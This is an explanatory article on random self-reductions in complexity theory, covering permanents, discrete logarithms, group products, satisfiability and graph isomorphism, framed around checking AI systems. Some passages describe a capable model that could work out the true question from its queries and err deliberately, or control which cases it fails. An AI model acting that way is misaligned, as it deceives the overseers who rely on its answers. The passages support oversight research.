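# Why natural-language questions lack the algebraic structure that random self-reductions require

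## What a random self-reduction requires of a set of questions

A random self-reduction computes the answer to a given question from the answers to random questions of the same kind, each drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the given question. If a program answers most questions correctly, a random self-reduction can use it to answer any question correctly with high probability, even if nobody knows which questions the program gets wrong.

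*Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) traces random self-reductions to 1984, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali used them to show that certain encryption schemes are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld later applied the technique to faulty programs. People who supervise AI systems also have a solver that is right most of the time, but they mostly ask it questions in ordinary language. Whether the technique works for those questions depends on what it requires of them.

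### Terms

The question space is the set of all questions that a solver may receive, and a function f assigns each question its correct answer. The solver is a black box, which computer scientists call an oracle. One can ask it questions and read its answers, but one cannot use its inner workings.

A probability distribution over the question space assigns each question a probability of being drawn. Under the uniform distribution, every question is equally likely. Average-case error is the probability that the solver gets a question drawn from a stated distribution wrong. Worst-case error is the probability of a wrong answer on the question where the solver does worst. A program that always fails on one question out of a thousand and never on the others has an average-case error of 0.1% under the uniform distribution but a worst-case error of 100%.

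A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set and can always be undone. (Formally, the operation must also be associative, and some member must leave every other member unchanged.) The shuffles of a deck of cards form a group because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle, and every shuffle can be reversed by another shuffle. The order of the shuffles affects the result, which the definition allows.

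A finite field, which has more structure, is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The standard example is the integers modulo a prime, where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 101, 60 + 50 is 9. The integers modulo 100 are not a field, because 2 times 50 is 0, which makes division by 2 impossible.

### An example with 101 questions

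A simple example uses the numbers from 0 to 100 as the questions, with arithmetic modulo 101, and f(x) = 7x as the answer to question x. To find f(20) without asking the solver about 20, one picks a random number r, say 90, and asks about 20 + r and r. The first query is 110, which is 9 modulo 101, and f(9) = 63. The second is 90, and f(90) = 630, which is 24 modulo 101. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives 63 − 24 = 39. This matches the direct calculation, 7 × 20 = 140, which is 39 modulo 101.

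The rule f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) works for every x and every r, since 7(x + r) − 7r = 7x.

The reduction is useful because each query, taken alone, is uniformly distributed. The number r is chosen uniformly, and x + r is also uniform whatever x is, because exactly one r produces each possible value y, namely y − x. Someone who saw only one of the two queries would therefore learn nothing about x, though seeing both would let them recover it by subtracting r from x + r.

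Now suppose the solver answers 100 of the 101 questions correctly but always gives the same wrong answer to the question 20. Asking it about 20 a hundred times does not help. The reduction does, because it fails only when one of its two queries is 20, which happens for at most 2 of the 101 possible values of r, whatever x is. This lowers the failure rate on the question 20 from 100% to about 2%, but raises it from zero to about 2% on every other question except 0, where both queries are the same number and the two errors cancel. Repeating the reduction with new random values of r and taking the most common answer can make the remaining failure rate as small as needed.

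### The definition

Erata and colleagues give the general form. Let X be the question space, Y the set of possible answers and R a set from which one draws the randomness r uniformly. A random self-reduction for f consists of

- query functions q₁, …, qₖ, each of which turns the given question x and the randomness r into a question uᵢ = qᵢ(x, r) in X;
- a recovery rule p, which takes x, r and the k answers and returns an answer in Y.

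For every fixed x, each uᵢ must be uniform over X when r is random. And for every x and every r, the rule must return the right answer:

f(x) = p(x, r, f(u₁), …, f(uₖ)).

In the example, k is 2, the query functions are x + r and r, and the recovery rule subtracts the second answer from the first.

The uniformity condition applies to each query separately, so the queries may depend on one another. In the example, the first query minus the second is always x.

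The same paper also defines an approximate version, in which the rule may fail for some values of r and may fail altogether on a small share of the questions. If the rule fails for one value of r, drawing another usually fixes the problem. But repetition doesn't help with questions on which the rule fails altogether, so the guarantee covers only most questions, as the solver's already did.

The recovery rule receives x itself, so a rule that ignored the solver and computed f(x) from scratch would satisfy the equation but be pointless. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, therefore also require the query functions and the recovery rule to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The technique is of interest when f is much harder to compute than that.

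### The guarantee

Let d be the solver's average-case error under the uniform distribution. Each query uᵢ is uniform, so the solver gets that query wrong with probability d. The reduction can fail only if at least one of the k answers is wrong. By the union bound, the elementary fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, this happens with probability at most

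d + d + … + d = kd.

This argument does not depend on x, so the bound holds for every question, including any that the solver always gets wrong on its own. If the solver errs on 1 question in 1,000 and the reduction makes three queries, the final answer is wrong with probability at most 0.3%. The union bound does not require the queries to be independent, so the definition can let them depend on one another.

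Running the whole procedure several times and taking the most common answer lowers the failure rate further. The randomness must be fresh each time, because the same r would send the same queries to the solver and bring back the same mistakes. If each run fails 0.3% of the time, the majority of three runs is wrong only if at least two fail, which happens less than once in 37,000 times. With five runs, this falls to about once in 3.7 million, but the procedure then needs 15 queries instead of one.

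The error falls exponentially with the number of runs, even when a single run is often wrong. Feigenbaum and Fortnow start with a reduction that is right for only three quarters of the random draws, and show that taking a vote over 24t runs reduces the error to at most 1 in 2ᵗ. So 240 runs suffice for an error below 1 in 1,000. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003), which summarizes the work of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, presents the same result with an error probability β that the user chooses. The corrected program is then right with probability 1 − β.

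Voting works reliably only if a single run is right more often than not, and the union bound guarantees this only when kd is below one half. A reduction with many queries therefore needs a more accurate solver. This happens with matrix permanents, where the number of queries grows with the size of the matrix.

The argument also assumes that the solver answers each query independently. A solver that received both x + r and r could work out x and then give wrong answers only for that x. An ordinary faulty program is unlikely to do this, but a capable AI model might, so one would have to send the queries to separate copies of the model that cannot communicate.

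### Four requirements

For a given kind of question, the guarantee depends on four things.

1. There must be an operation that yields new questions. Applied to the given question and some random numbers, it has to produce other members of the same question space. It is no use if the results are malformed, or belong to a different problem that the solver was never built for.
2. There must be a query distribution that one can sample and that does not depend on the given question. If the queries for one question look different from the queries for another, the solver may do well on the first kind and badly on the second, and a low average says nothing about either.
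3. There must be an exact recovery rule. When the solver's answers to the queries are right, the rule must return the right answer to the original question, and it must be much easier to carry out than answering that question directly.
4. The solver must have low error on that same distribution. Good results on some other collection of questions do not count by themselves, though a bound on how far the two distributions differ can sometimes carry part of the result across.

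A set of questions can meet some of these requirements without meeting the rest. For example, the questions could still be the numbers modulo 101, but with a coin toss for each number deciding whether its correct answer is yes or no. Adding r still yields new questions, and x + r is still uniform. But the answers at x + r and r contain no information about the answer at x, so no rule can recover it from them. The questions keep their group structure, but the answers are no longer related to it.

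Random self-reductions usually meet these requirements by using a group or a field, but the definition requires neither. Feigenbaum and Fortnow allow each query to have any distribution, uniform or not, that depends only on the length of the given question, and they let later queries depend on the answers to earlier ones. The solver's average-case error must then be measured over whatever distribution the reduction produces, but the union bound applies unchanged.

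A group on its own can be enough, with no multiplication or division as in a field. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a paper on what language models can compute without writing out intermediate steps, contains a reduction for the problem of multiplying a list of members of a finite group. Take a list of two, g₁ and g₂, which might be two shuffles of a deck. Draw three random members h₀, h₁ and h₂, and replace the list by

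h₀⁻¹ g₁ h₁ and h₁⁻¹ g₂ h₂,

where h⁻¹ is the member that undoes h. In the product of the new list, h₁ and h₁⁻¹ meet in the middle and cancel, which leaves h₀⁻¹ (g₁g₂) h₂. Since one knows h₀ and h₂, one can strip them off and read the answer to the original question. The new list is uniform over all lists of two, because for each choice of h₀ every possible list arises from exactly one choice of h₁ and h₂. The same cancellation works for a list of any length. A single query is enough, so the failure rate on every list is at most d.

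### Why supervisors of AI want such a guarantee

Developers usually report a model's average accuracy over some distribution of inputs. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that this average gives no guarantee for any particular input. The paper proposes training models to prove each answer to a checking algorithm, which is a different approach from random self-reduction.

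The gap matters most if the errors are not scattered at random. Suppose a model answers a million questions, and the answers to 500 of them determine whether something dangerous goes ahead. With an error rate of 0.05%, the model could get all 500 wrong.

The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raises this problem in its research agenda. The team hopes for theorems showing that training with enough resources yields an honest model, and expects them to guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε for a small tolerance ε. Standard learning theory treats the failures as random draws from the data, but in the worst case for safety, the model is capable enough to control which cases fail.

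*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through one such argument. Two AI systems debate an answer, a human judges, and training rewards the winner. Training reaches only approximately optimal play, so a small fraction of wrong answers remains. Nobody has a good way to tell where the human judgement fails, so the paper assumes that each remaining error does the greatest possible harm. The argument therefore holds only in low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause a disaster. The paper also raises the possibility that human judges are less likely to err where an error would be severe, which would leave mostly harmless mistakes.

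A model's errors can cluster without any deliberate deception. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training for human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, which concentrates the remaining ones among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and the mistakes reviewers overlook are not always harmful. It is still a good reason not to treat the remaining errors as random.

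A random self-reduction would deal with clustered errors whatever their cause. Each query has the same distribution whether the original question is trivial or one of the 500, so the content of a single query gives a copy of the model no information about which kind of question it came from. With three queries and an error rate of 0.05% on the query distribution, each of the 500 would have at most a 0.15% chance of a wrong result, even without repeating the procedure.

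Theorists already use this kind of algebraic structure in oversight protocols. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a protocol in which a weak verifier checks a single, untrusted AI system. The protocol requires the oracle that the verifier and the AI consult to be a low-degree polynomial over a finite field.

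## Permanents and discrete logarithms: problems that meet every requirement

Every low-degree polynomial over a large enough finite field has a random self-reduction. The best-known example is the permanent of a square matrix.

The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of all products of n entries that take one entry from each row and no two from the same column. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has two such products, so its permanent is ad + bc. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the products. It can be computed quickly, but nobody has found a fast way to compute the permanent. Feigenbaum and Fortnow point out that the permanent is complete for #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions. A fast method for permanents would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class.

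Each product contains exactly n entries, so the permanent is a polynomial of degree n in the n² entries of the matrix. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) identifies this as the algebraic fact behind the reduction.

### A random line through the matrix

Erata and colleagues credit the reduction to a 1989 paper by Richard Lipton. Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum had already used the same construction in terms of arithmetic circuits, according to Feigenbaum and Fortnow, but Lipton was the first to state it for polynomials and apply it to the permanent.

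Let M be the given n × n matrix, with entries from the integers modulo a prime p. The reduction draws a random matrix R of the same size. As t varies, the matrices M + tR form a line through M. Each entry of M + tR has the form m + tr, so the permanent of M + tR is a polynomial q(t) of degree at most n, and q(0) is the permanent of M. The reduction asks the solver for q(1), q(2), …, q(n + 1) and works out q(0) from them.

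The line helps because a polynomial in many variables can have exponentially many coefficients, too many to write down, but has only n + 1 along the line (Sudan, Redlich and Saraf, 2007, *Lecture 16*).

Here is an example modulo 11. Let M have rows (3, 5) and (2, 7). Its permanent is 3 × 7 + 5 × 2 = 31, which is 9. Let the random matrix R have rows (1, 4) and (6, 2). The three queries are then:

- M + R, with rows (4, 9) and (8, 9) and permanent 36 + 72 = 108, which is 9;
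- M + 2R, with rows (5, 2) and (3, 0) and permanent 0 + 6 = 6;
- M + 3R, with rows (6, 6) and (9, 2) and permanent 12 + 54 = 66, which is 0.

For a polynomial of degree 2, the recovery rule is q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). This gives 27 − 18 + 0 = 9, the permanent of M.

The rule works for every M and every R. If q(t) = a + bt + ct², then

3(a + b + c) − 3(a + 2b + 4c) + (a + 3b + 9c) = a,

because the terms in b and c cancel. For a 3 × 3 matrix, whose permanent has degree 3, the multipliers are 4, −6, 4 and −1. In general they are binomial coefficients with alternating signs.

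A rule of this kind exists because d + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree at most d. The University of Washington's *Lecture 17* proves this using the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d zeros. If two different polynomials of degree at most d agreed at d + 1 points, their difference would be a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d with at least d + 1 zeros, which is impossible.

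Each query M + tR is uniform over all matrices, whatever M is, because for any nonzero t and any matrix N, exactly one R makes M + tR equal to N, namely R = (N − M)/t.

The reduction uses a field because it divides by t. The integers modulo 10 are not a field, and there 2R has only even entries, so M + 2R would reveal which entries of M are odd.

The reduction can't query t = 0 because that would send M itself to the solver. It therefore needs d + 1 different nonzero values of t, so the field must have more than d + 1 elements. For a 2 × 2 matrix modulo 3, only t = 1 and t = 2 are available, and two points don't determine a polynomial of degree 2. For example, adding (t − 1)(t − 2) to q(t) changes neither q(1) nor q(2), but it changes q(0) by 2.

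If the field is too small, Sudan and colleagues suggest replacing it with a larger field that contains it. The queries are then matrices with entries from the larger field, so the solver has to be reliable on those too. None of this is necessary modulo 2, because −1 and 1 are equal there, so the permanent equals the determinant.

Polynomials of degree 1 give the simplest reductions, and researchers still use them. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) considers programs that first process a matrix A and then multiply it by each vector v that arrives. To get the right result for every A, the reduction runs the program on A + X and X, where X is a uniformly random matrix, and subtracts one product from the other, since (A + X)v − Xv = Av. Before this step, another part of the construction raises the program's success rate, which can start at only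 a small probability α. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to 1/α.

### How accurate the solver must be

The reduction for permanents makes n + 1 queries, so the union bound guarantees that a single run is right more than half the time only if the solver's error is below 1/(2(n + 1)). That is 1 in 6 for 2 × 2 matrices and 1 in 202 for 100 × 100 matrices. Lecture notes from the University of Washington assume an error of at most 1/(3(n + 1)), which makes each run right at least two thirds of the time.

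One incorrect answer makes a run's result wrong. If the solver had returned 5 instead of 6 for M + 2R, the rule would have given 27 − 15 + 0 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, instead of the correct 9.

A reduction can tolerate some wrong answers if it asks about more points than necessary. The Berlekamp–Welch algorithm, from the theory of error-correcting codes, recovers a polynomial of degree d from m values if more than (m + d)/2 of them are right. Modulo 11, the line through a 2 × 2 matrix has ten points with nonzero t. At least seven of the ten answers must be right, so the reduction still succeeds with up to three wrong answers, even if we don't know in advance which ones are wrong.

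*The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010) lists four versions of the reduction, which work with less and less accurate solvers:

| Share of matrices the solver must get right | Path through M | How one recovers the polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/(3n) | line | ordinary interpolation |
| slightly more than 3/4 | line | Berlekamp–Welch |
| slightly more than 1/2 | curve | Berlekamp–Welch |
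| 1 divided by a fixed power of n | curve | list decoding |

The threshold is 3/4 because errors can cluster on some lines. If the solver is wrong on just under a quarter of all matrices, its errors could fill half the points on almost half of the lines, but not on most lines. Most runs therefore succeed, and a vote over several random lines gives the right answer.

On a curve such as M + tR + t²S, where R and S are random matrices, any two queries are independent. Few curves therefore contain many more errors than average. But the polynomial has degree 2n instead of n, so it takes more points to determine.

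Below one half, the wrong answers can outnumber the right ones. List decoding then produces a short list of candidate polynomials, and a further step has to pick the right one.

All four versions need exact arithmetic. Over the real or complex numbers, there is no uniform distribution over all matrices. One can draw the entries of R from a normal distribution instead, but when t is small, M + tR is close to M, so the query distribution depends on M.

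*The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* avoids this by putting a random matrix at t = 0 and the given matrix at t = 1. It queries the solver only at tiny values of t, where the matrices are almost indistinguishable from random ones. This works if the solver computes the permanent exactly for slightly more than three quarters of the random matrices.

The method fails if the solver's answers are only approximate, because extrapolating from tiny values of t to t = 1 magnifies small errors. For a polynomial of degree 2 and queries at t = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the recovery rule multiplies the first answer by about 4,750, so an error of 0.001 in that answer becomes an error of almost 5 in the result. The paper concludes that approximate permanents require a fundamentally new approach.

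### The discrete logarithm

The reduction for discrete logarithms needs only one query and no polynomials. Under multiplication modulo 11, the numbers from 1 to 10 form a group, and the powers of 2 give all of them: 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1. The discrete logarithm of x to base 2 is the exponent k, from 0 to 9, for which 2ᵏ is x. Modulo 11, one can read k off the list, but for a prime with hundreds of digits the list would be far too long to write out. Many cryptographic systems rely on the problem being hard.

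To find the base-2 logarithm of 9 modulo 11, one draws a random exponent, say 7, and multiplies 9 by 2⁷. Since 2⁷ = 128 is 7 modulo 11, the product is 9 × 7 = 63, which is 8 modulo 11. The solver returns 3 as the logarithm of 8. Multiplying by 2⁷ added 7 to the logarithm, so the logarithm of 9 is 3 − 7 = −4, which is 6 modulo 10. Exponents work modulo 10 because 2¹⁰ is 1 modulo 11, so adding 10 to an exponent changes nothing. The result is correct, since 2⁶ = 64 is 9 modulo 11.

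The query is uniform over the group because each of the ten members equals 9 × 2ʳ for exactly one r from 0 to 9. It would not be uniform with 3 as the base, because the powers of 3 are only 3, 9, 5, 4 and 1.

To check an answer, one raises 2 to that power, which is fast even for very large numbers. One can therefore draw new values of r until an answer passes the check, without taking a vote. If the solver is right for only 1% of the group, this takes about 100 attempts on average for any member of the group.

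Cryptographers value random self-reductions because users choose their keys at random, so the underlying problem must be hard on random instances and not just on some instances. *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019) notes that if a problem has a random self-reduction, random instances are essentially as hard as the hardest ones, so one can produce a hard instance by drawing one at random. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) attributes the reduction for discrete logarithms to Blum and Micali's *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits* (1984). That paper describes a generator of random-looking bits and shows that any efficient way to predict the next bit better than chance would yield an efficient way to compute discrete logarithms.

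The reduction randomizes x but keeps the prime and the base. Suppose a solver works perfectly for 99% of primes but fails on every question modulo one particular prime. Its average accuracy over all primes is high, but every query about that prime stays within the same group, where all the answers are wrong. We therefore have to measure the solver's error within the group we care about. The reduction for permanents has the same limit, since every query matrix has the same size as M and uses the same prime.

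A faster algorithm for discrete logarithms does not invalidate the reduction, because the logarithm of x still equals the logarithm of (x × 2ʳ) minus r. Peter Shor found such an algorithm for quantum computers in 1994, and it threatens the cryptography based on the problem, but the reduction remains valid.

### Products in a group

The reduction described earlier for a product of two group members extends to a product of n members g₁, …, gₙ. It draws random members h₀, …, hₙ and replaces each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ.

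On an ordinary computer, the reduction takes more work than it saves, because preparing the new list takes 2n multiplications, while multiplying the original list directly takes only n − 1. But each new entry depends on only one gᵢ and two random members, so a parallel computer can prepare all the entries at the same time. This makes the reduction useful for solvers that can do a lot in parallel but only a few steps in sequence.

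*Ceiling of a Task* uses it to study such a solver. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. It can do more steps only by writing out intermediate results, its chain of thought. The paper considers lists of elements from A₅, the group of the 60 shuffles of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. It shows that without a chain of thought, a transformer can do no better than guessing on long random lists, so its accuracy is about 1 in 60.

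The proof takes its reduction from a 2013 paper by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola and uses it in the opposite direction from error correction. It supposes that some circuit with a fixed number of steps does slightly better than 1 in 60 on average. The reduction would turn that circuit into one of the same kind that is right on every list, which would contradict a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory.

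An ordinary vote could fail here, because a wrong answer could be more common than the right one. Because h₀ is random, though, the solver's errors follow the same pattern for every list. Over many runs of the reduction, the counts of the 60 possible answers form this pattern, shifted by the right answer. The circuit stores the pattern in advance and searches for the shift that fits the counts.

Two different shifts could both fit only if the pattern repeats. In A₅ such a pattern would have to be almost flat, so the solver would be no better than guessing. The argument fails in S₅, the group of all 120 shuffles of five objects, because a solver can work out whether the product takes an odd or an even number of swaps and guess the rest, which makes it right 1 time in 60 instead of 1 in 120. The reduction still works for S₅, but it cannot turn that solver into a perfect one.

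The experiments agree with the theory. Small transformers that had learned to write out the running product had perfect accuracy on lists of up to 128 members. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

The paper also gives the problem in words to the Qwen3 family of open-weight language models. The prompt gives an object's starting orientation and a list of rotations, and the model must name the final orientation. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model was right for 62% of lists of four rotations and 29% of lists of eight. Without it, no Qwen3 model scored above 3%.

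These questions are in ordinary language and have an exact random self-reduction. Each phrase stands for one member of the group, so the same phrases can express the randomized list. In principle, the reduction could correct the model on lists of four. If the model is right on 62% of random lists, a majority vote over roughly 90 separate runs would be right at least 99% of the time on any list. The structure comes from the group, though, and most questions in English have no underlying group.

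### Where each requirement comes from

A different algebraic fact supplies each of the first three requirements:

| | Permanent | Discrete logarithm | Product of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | One can add matrices over a field | One can multiply members of the group | One can insert random members and their inverses |
| Uniform queries | Every nonzero t has an inverse | Powers of the base reach every member | For fixed h₀, one choice of the other hᵢ gives each list |
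| Recovery rule | n + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree n | Multiplying members adds their exponents | Neighbouring random members cancel |

The fourth requirement, a solver with low error on the query distribution, does not follow from the algebra. But the queries are uniform and easy to draw, so one can test a solver on that distribution. For discrete logarithms, one draws an exponent k, computes 2ᵏ and checks whether the solver returns k. For lists, one multiplies the members directly and compares the product with the solver's answer.

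Permanents are harder to check, but Sudan and colleagues describe an interactive protocol for checking a solver's answer. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a weighted sum of the permanents of n smaller matrices, each missing one row and one column. The checker draws a curve through these smaller matrices and asks the solver for the polynomial that gives the permanent along it. If the polynomial is consistent with the original answer, the checker picks a random point on the curve and tests the permanent there in the same way. This continues until the matrix has a single entry. A wrong answer survives with probability at most n³/p, which is tiny for a large prime p. The solver must produce the polynomials as well as the answer.

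### Ajtai's reduction for lattices

Miklós Ajtai published a reduction in 1996 in which the random questions belong to a different problem from the original one. A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of given vectors, like the crossing points of an endless grid. The shortest vector problem is to find the shortest step from one lattice point to another. This is hard in hundreds of dimensions because the given vectors may all be long while a complicated combination of them is short.

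As Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) summarize the result in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, an algorithm that finds shortest vectors in most lattices from a certain distribution yields one that finds approximately shortest vectors in every lattice.

The random lattices come from lists of random vectors modulo some number. The solver must find small whole-number coefficients, not all zero, that make the vectors add up to zero. In outline, the reduction draws random points of the given lattice, divides space into small cells, and gives the solver the labels of the cells the points fall in. If the solver's coefficients make the labels cancel, the same combination of the points leads to a lattice vector shorter than the starting ones, and the reduction repeats the process with the shorter vectors.

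The lattice reduction meets some of the requirements. It produces random questions whose distribution is almost the same for every lattice. But the questions come from a special family, and the recovery rule returns only an approximation, a vector that is not too much longer than the shortest one in the given lattice. Bogdanov and Trevisan accordingly reserve the term "random self-reduction" for reductions from a problem to itself.

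The weaker result is still valuable for cryptography. It shows that anyone who can break randomly chosen keys can also approximate shortest vectors in every lattice, which cryptographers have reason to think is hard. Daniele Micciancio and Oded Regev later improved the approximation. But Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that even the improved versions concern problems that are unlikely to be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

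## Satisfiability and graph isomorphism: exact problems where relabelling is not enough

Satisfiability is as precise as the permanent, but nobody has found a random self-reduction for it. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for its variables makes a logical formula true. For example, the formula

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

is true when x and z are true and y is false, so it is satisfiable. Each part in brackets is a clause, and each variable or negated variable in a clause is a literal.

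Anyone can check a yes answer to a satisfiability question quickly by putting the values that make the formula true into it, but finding those values is harder. Satisfiability is NP-complete because it is also at least as hard as every other problem whose yes answers are quick to check.

### The orbit of a formula

Two simple changes leave the answer alone. One can rename the variables, for example by swapping x and z throughout. One can also negate a variable throughout, so that y becomes "not y" and "not y" becomes y. Doing both to the formula above gives

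(z or not y) and (not z or x) and (y or not x),

which is true when all three variables are true. Any solution of the old formula gives a solution of the new one, and the other way round.

These relabellings form a group, and the formulas they can reach from a given formula make up that formula's orbit. A random relabelling therefore gives a random member of the orbit. Relabelling does not change the answer, so the recovery rule returns the answer to the relabelled formula as it is. But the query distribution depends on the given formula, because different formulas can have different orbits.

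With 50 variables, there are 50! ways to rename them and 2⁵⁰ ways to choose which ones to negate, which gives about 10⁷⁹·⁵ relabellings. Three of the 50 variables can be chosen in 19,600 ways and negated in eight, which gives 156,800 possible three-literal clauses. About 10⁶⁶⁴ formulas can be made from 200 different clauses. These formulas therefore fall into at least 10⁵⁸⁴ orbits, and relabelling a formula never moves it from one orbit to another.

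Suppose a solver is wrong on every formula in one orbit and right on all the others. Its average-case error under the uniform distribution could be less than 1 in 10⁵⁸⁴, but a vote over a thousand relabellings of a formula in that orbit would still be wrong, because the solver would give the same wrong answer for each one. Relabelling helps when the errors depend on the labels. If the solver is right on 90% of an orbit, a vote over many random relabellings gives the right answer with high probability for any formula in it.

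Adding more kinds of changes would make the orbits larger but could never merge them all, because a change that preserves satisfiability turns satisfiable formulas only into satisfiable ones. The queries for a satisfiable formula therefore never overlap with those for an unsatisfiable one. If only 1 formula in 1,000 is unsatisfiable, a solver that always answers yes has an average-case error of 0.1%, but it is wrong on every query that such changes can produce from an unsatisfiable formula. Rewording a yes/no question in English without changing its answer has the same limitation.

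So a random self-reduction for a yes/no problem must be able to produce queries whose answers differ from the original answer, and it needs a rule for recovering the original answer from the new ones. The reduction for discrete logarithms does this by changing the logarithm by a known amount.

### Renumbering a graph

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices of one can turn it into the other. The graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two given graphs are isomorphic.

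Four numbered vertices have six possible edges between them, which gives 64 graphs in 11 isomorphism classes. Twelve of the 64 are paths through all four vertices, and four are stars, in which one vertex is joined to the other three. Renumbering a path at random gives each of the 12 paths with equal probability and never gives a star or any other graph. The new graph contains no information about the original numbering, but it always reveals that the original was a path.

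One can randomize a question about two graphs by randomly renumbering the vertices of each graph separately. This makes each graph a uniformly random member of its isomorphism class but never moves it to a different class. If a solver makes mistakes whenever one particular class is involved, it will therefore make them on every renumbered version of a question involving that class.

Randomness within a class still has other uses. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson used it to let a powerful but untrusted prover convince a verifier that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, renumbers its vertices at random and asks the prover which graph it came from. The prover can always tell if the graphs are not isomorphic, but can only guess if they are, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

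More algebraic structure does not always make a random self-reduction possible. *Average-Case Complexity of Quantum Stabilizer Decoding* (2025) studies the problem of removing errors from data protected by a quantum error-correcting code. It proves that no random self-reduction can turn arbitrary cases of this problem into the standard random version. It also proves that two natural ways of scrambling a case fail even if they only have to work for some cases. The corresponding problem for ordinary codes amounts to solving linear equations modulo 2 when some of the equations are wrong. That problem also had no known reduction for a long time, and the first one found covers only relatively easy cases, where nearly all of the code's codewords contain about the same number of ones.

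### Two theorems about NP-complete problems

Although relabelling fails for satisfiability, a more sophisticated operation might work. Two theorems make one kind of reduction unlikely, whatever operation it uses.

Both concern the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly general kinds of question. Satisfiability is on the first level because it asks whether there is a choice of values that makes a formula true. A second-level question might ask whether there is a choice of values for some variables that makes the formula true for every choice of the others. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every". If the hierarchy collapsed to its third level, one could efficiently rewrite any question in it to use at most three of these phrases. Most complexity theorists think the hierarchy does not collapse this way, but nobody has proved it.

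In 1993, Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive random self-reduction, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. A reduction is non-adaptive if it chooses all its queries before it sees any answers, as the reduction for permanents does. Earlier results had covered reductions with one query or two uniform queries. This theorem covers any number of queries up to a fixed power of the question's length.

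The proof requires the distribution of each query to depend only on the length of the given question. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that this makes the result fragile. If the distribution depended even exponentially slightly on anything else about the question, the theorem would no longer apply, although the reduction would work just as well in practice.

Their own theorem, from 2006, removes this restriction. It applies to any procedure that solves an NP-complete problem on every input with the help of a solver that is right on most questions, under these conditions:

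- The procedure is non-adaptive, but its queries may depend on the input in any way.
- The solver's questions belong to a problem in NP, so a yes answer has a certificate that one can check quickly.
- The distribution used to measure the solver's error is samplable, meaning that a fast program can draw questions from it.
- The procedure works with every solver whose error is low enough, whatever its inner workings.

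Such a procedure would also collapse the hierarchy to its third level, so the theorem covers reductions to other problems in NP. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no non-adaptive reduction can use the worst-case hardness of satisfiability to prove that a cryptographic system is hard to break on average.

An unconditional proof that satisfiability has no random self-reduction would also prove that P and NP differ. If P equalled NP, a recovery rule could decide satisfiability in polynomial time without using the solver, which the formal definition allows. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, according to both Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

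The many AI proofs of autumn 2026 have not changed this. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) discusses OpenAI's solutions to 372 open problems and concludes that none brings an answer closer. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that later in October OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time. The two theorems don't depend on that conjecture, since an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial.

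### How the verifier catches a lying prover

The proof of the first theorem shows that a random self-reduction would let an untrusted prover convince a verifier that a formula is unsatisfiable. Values that make a formula true certify that it is satisfiable, but unsatisfiability has no obvious certificate, because a certificate would have to show that every choice of values fails.

Suppose satisfiability had a random self-reduction with three queries that always gave the right result when the answers to its queries were right. The verifier runs it on the given formula 243 times with fresh randomness and sends all 729 queries to the prover. The prover must answer every query and supply satisfying values for each "yes". The verifier accepts the formula as unsatisfiable only if all 243 runs return "no".

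The prover cannot fake a yes, so it can lie only by answering "no" to a satisfiable query. To limit such lies, the verifier uses the expected share of yes answers, which is the same for all formulas of the same length because their query distribution is the same. The verifier therefore needs only one number for each query position and length, and the theorem does not require anyone to know how to compute it.

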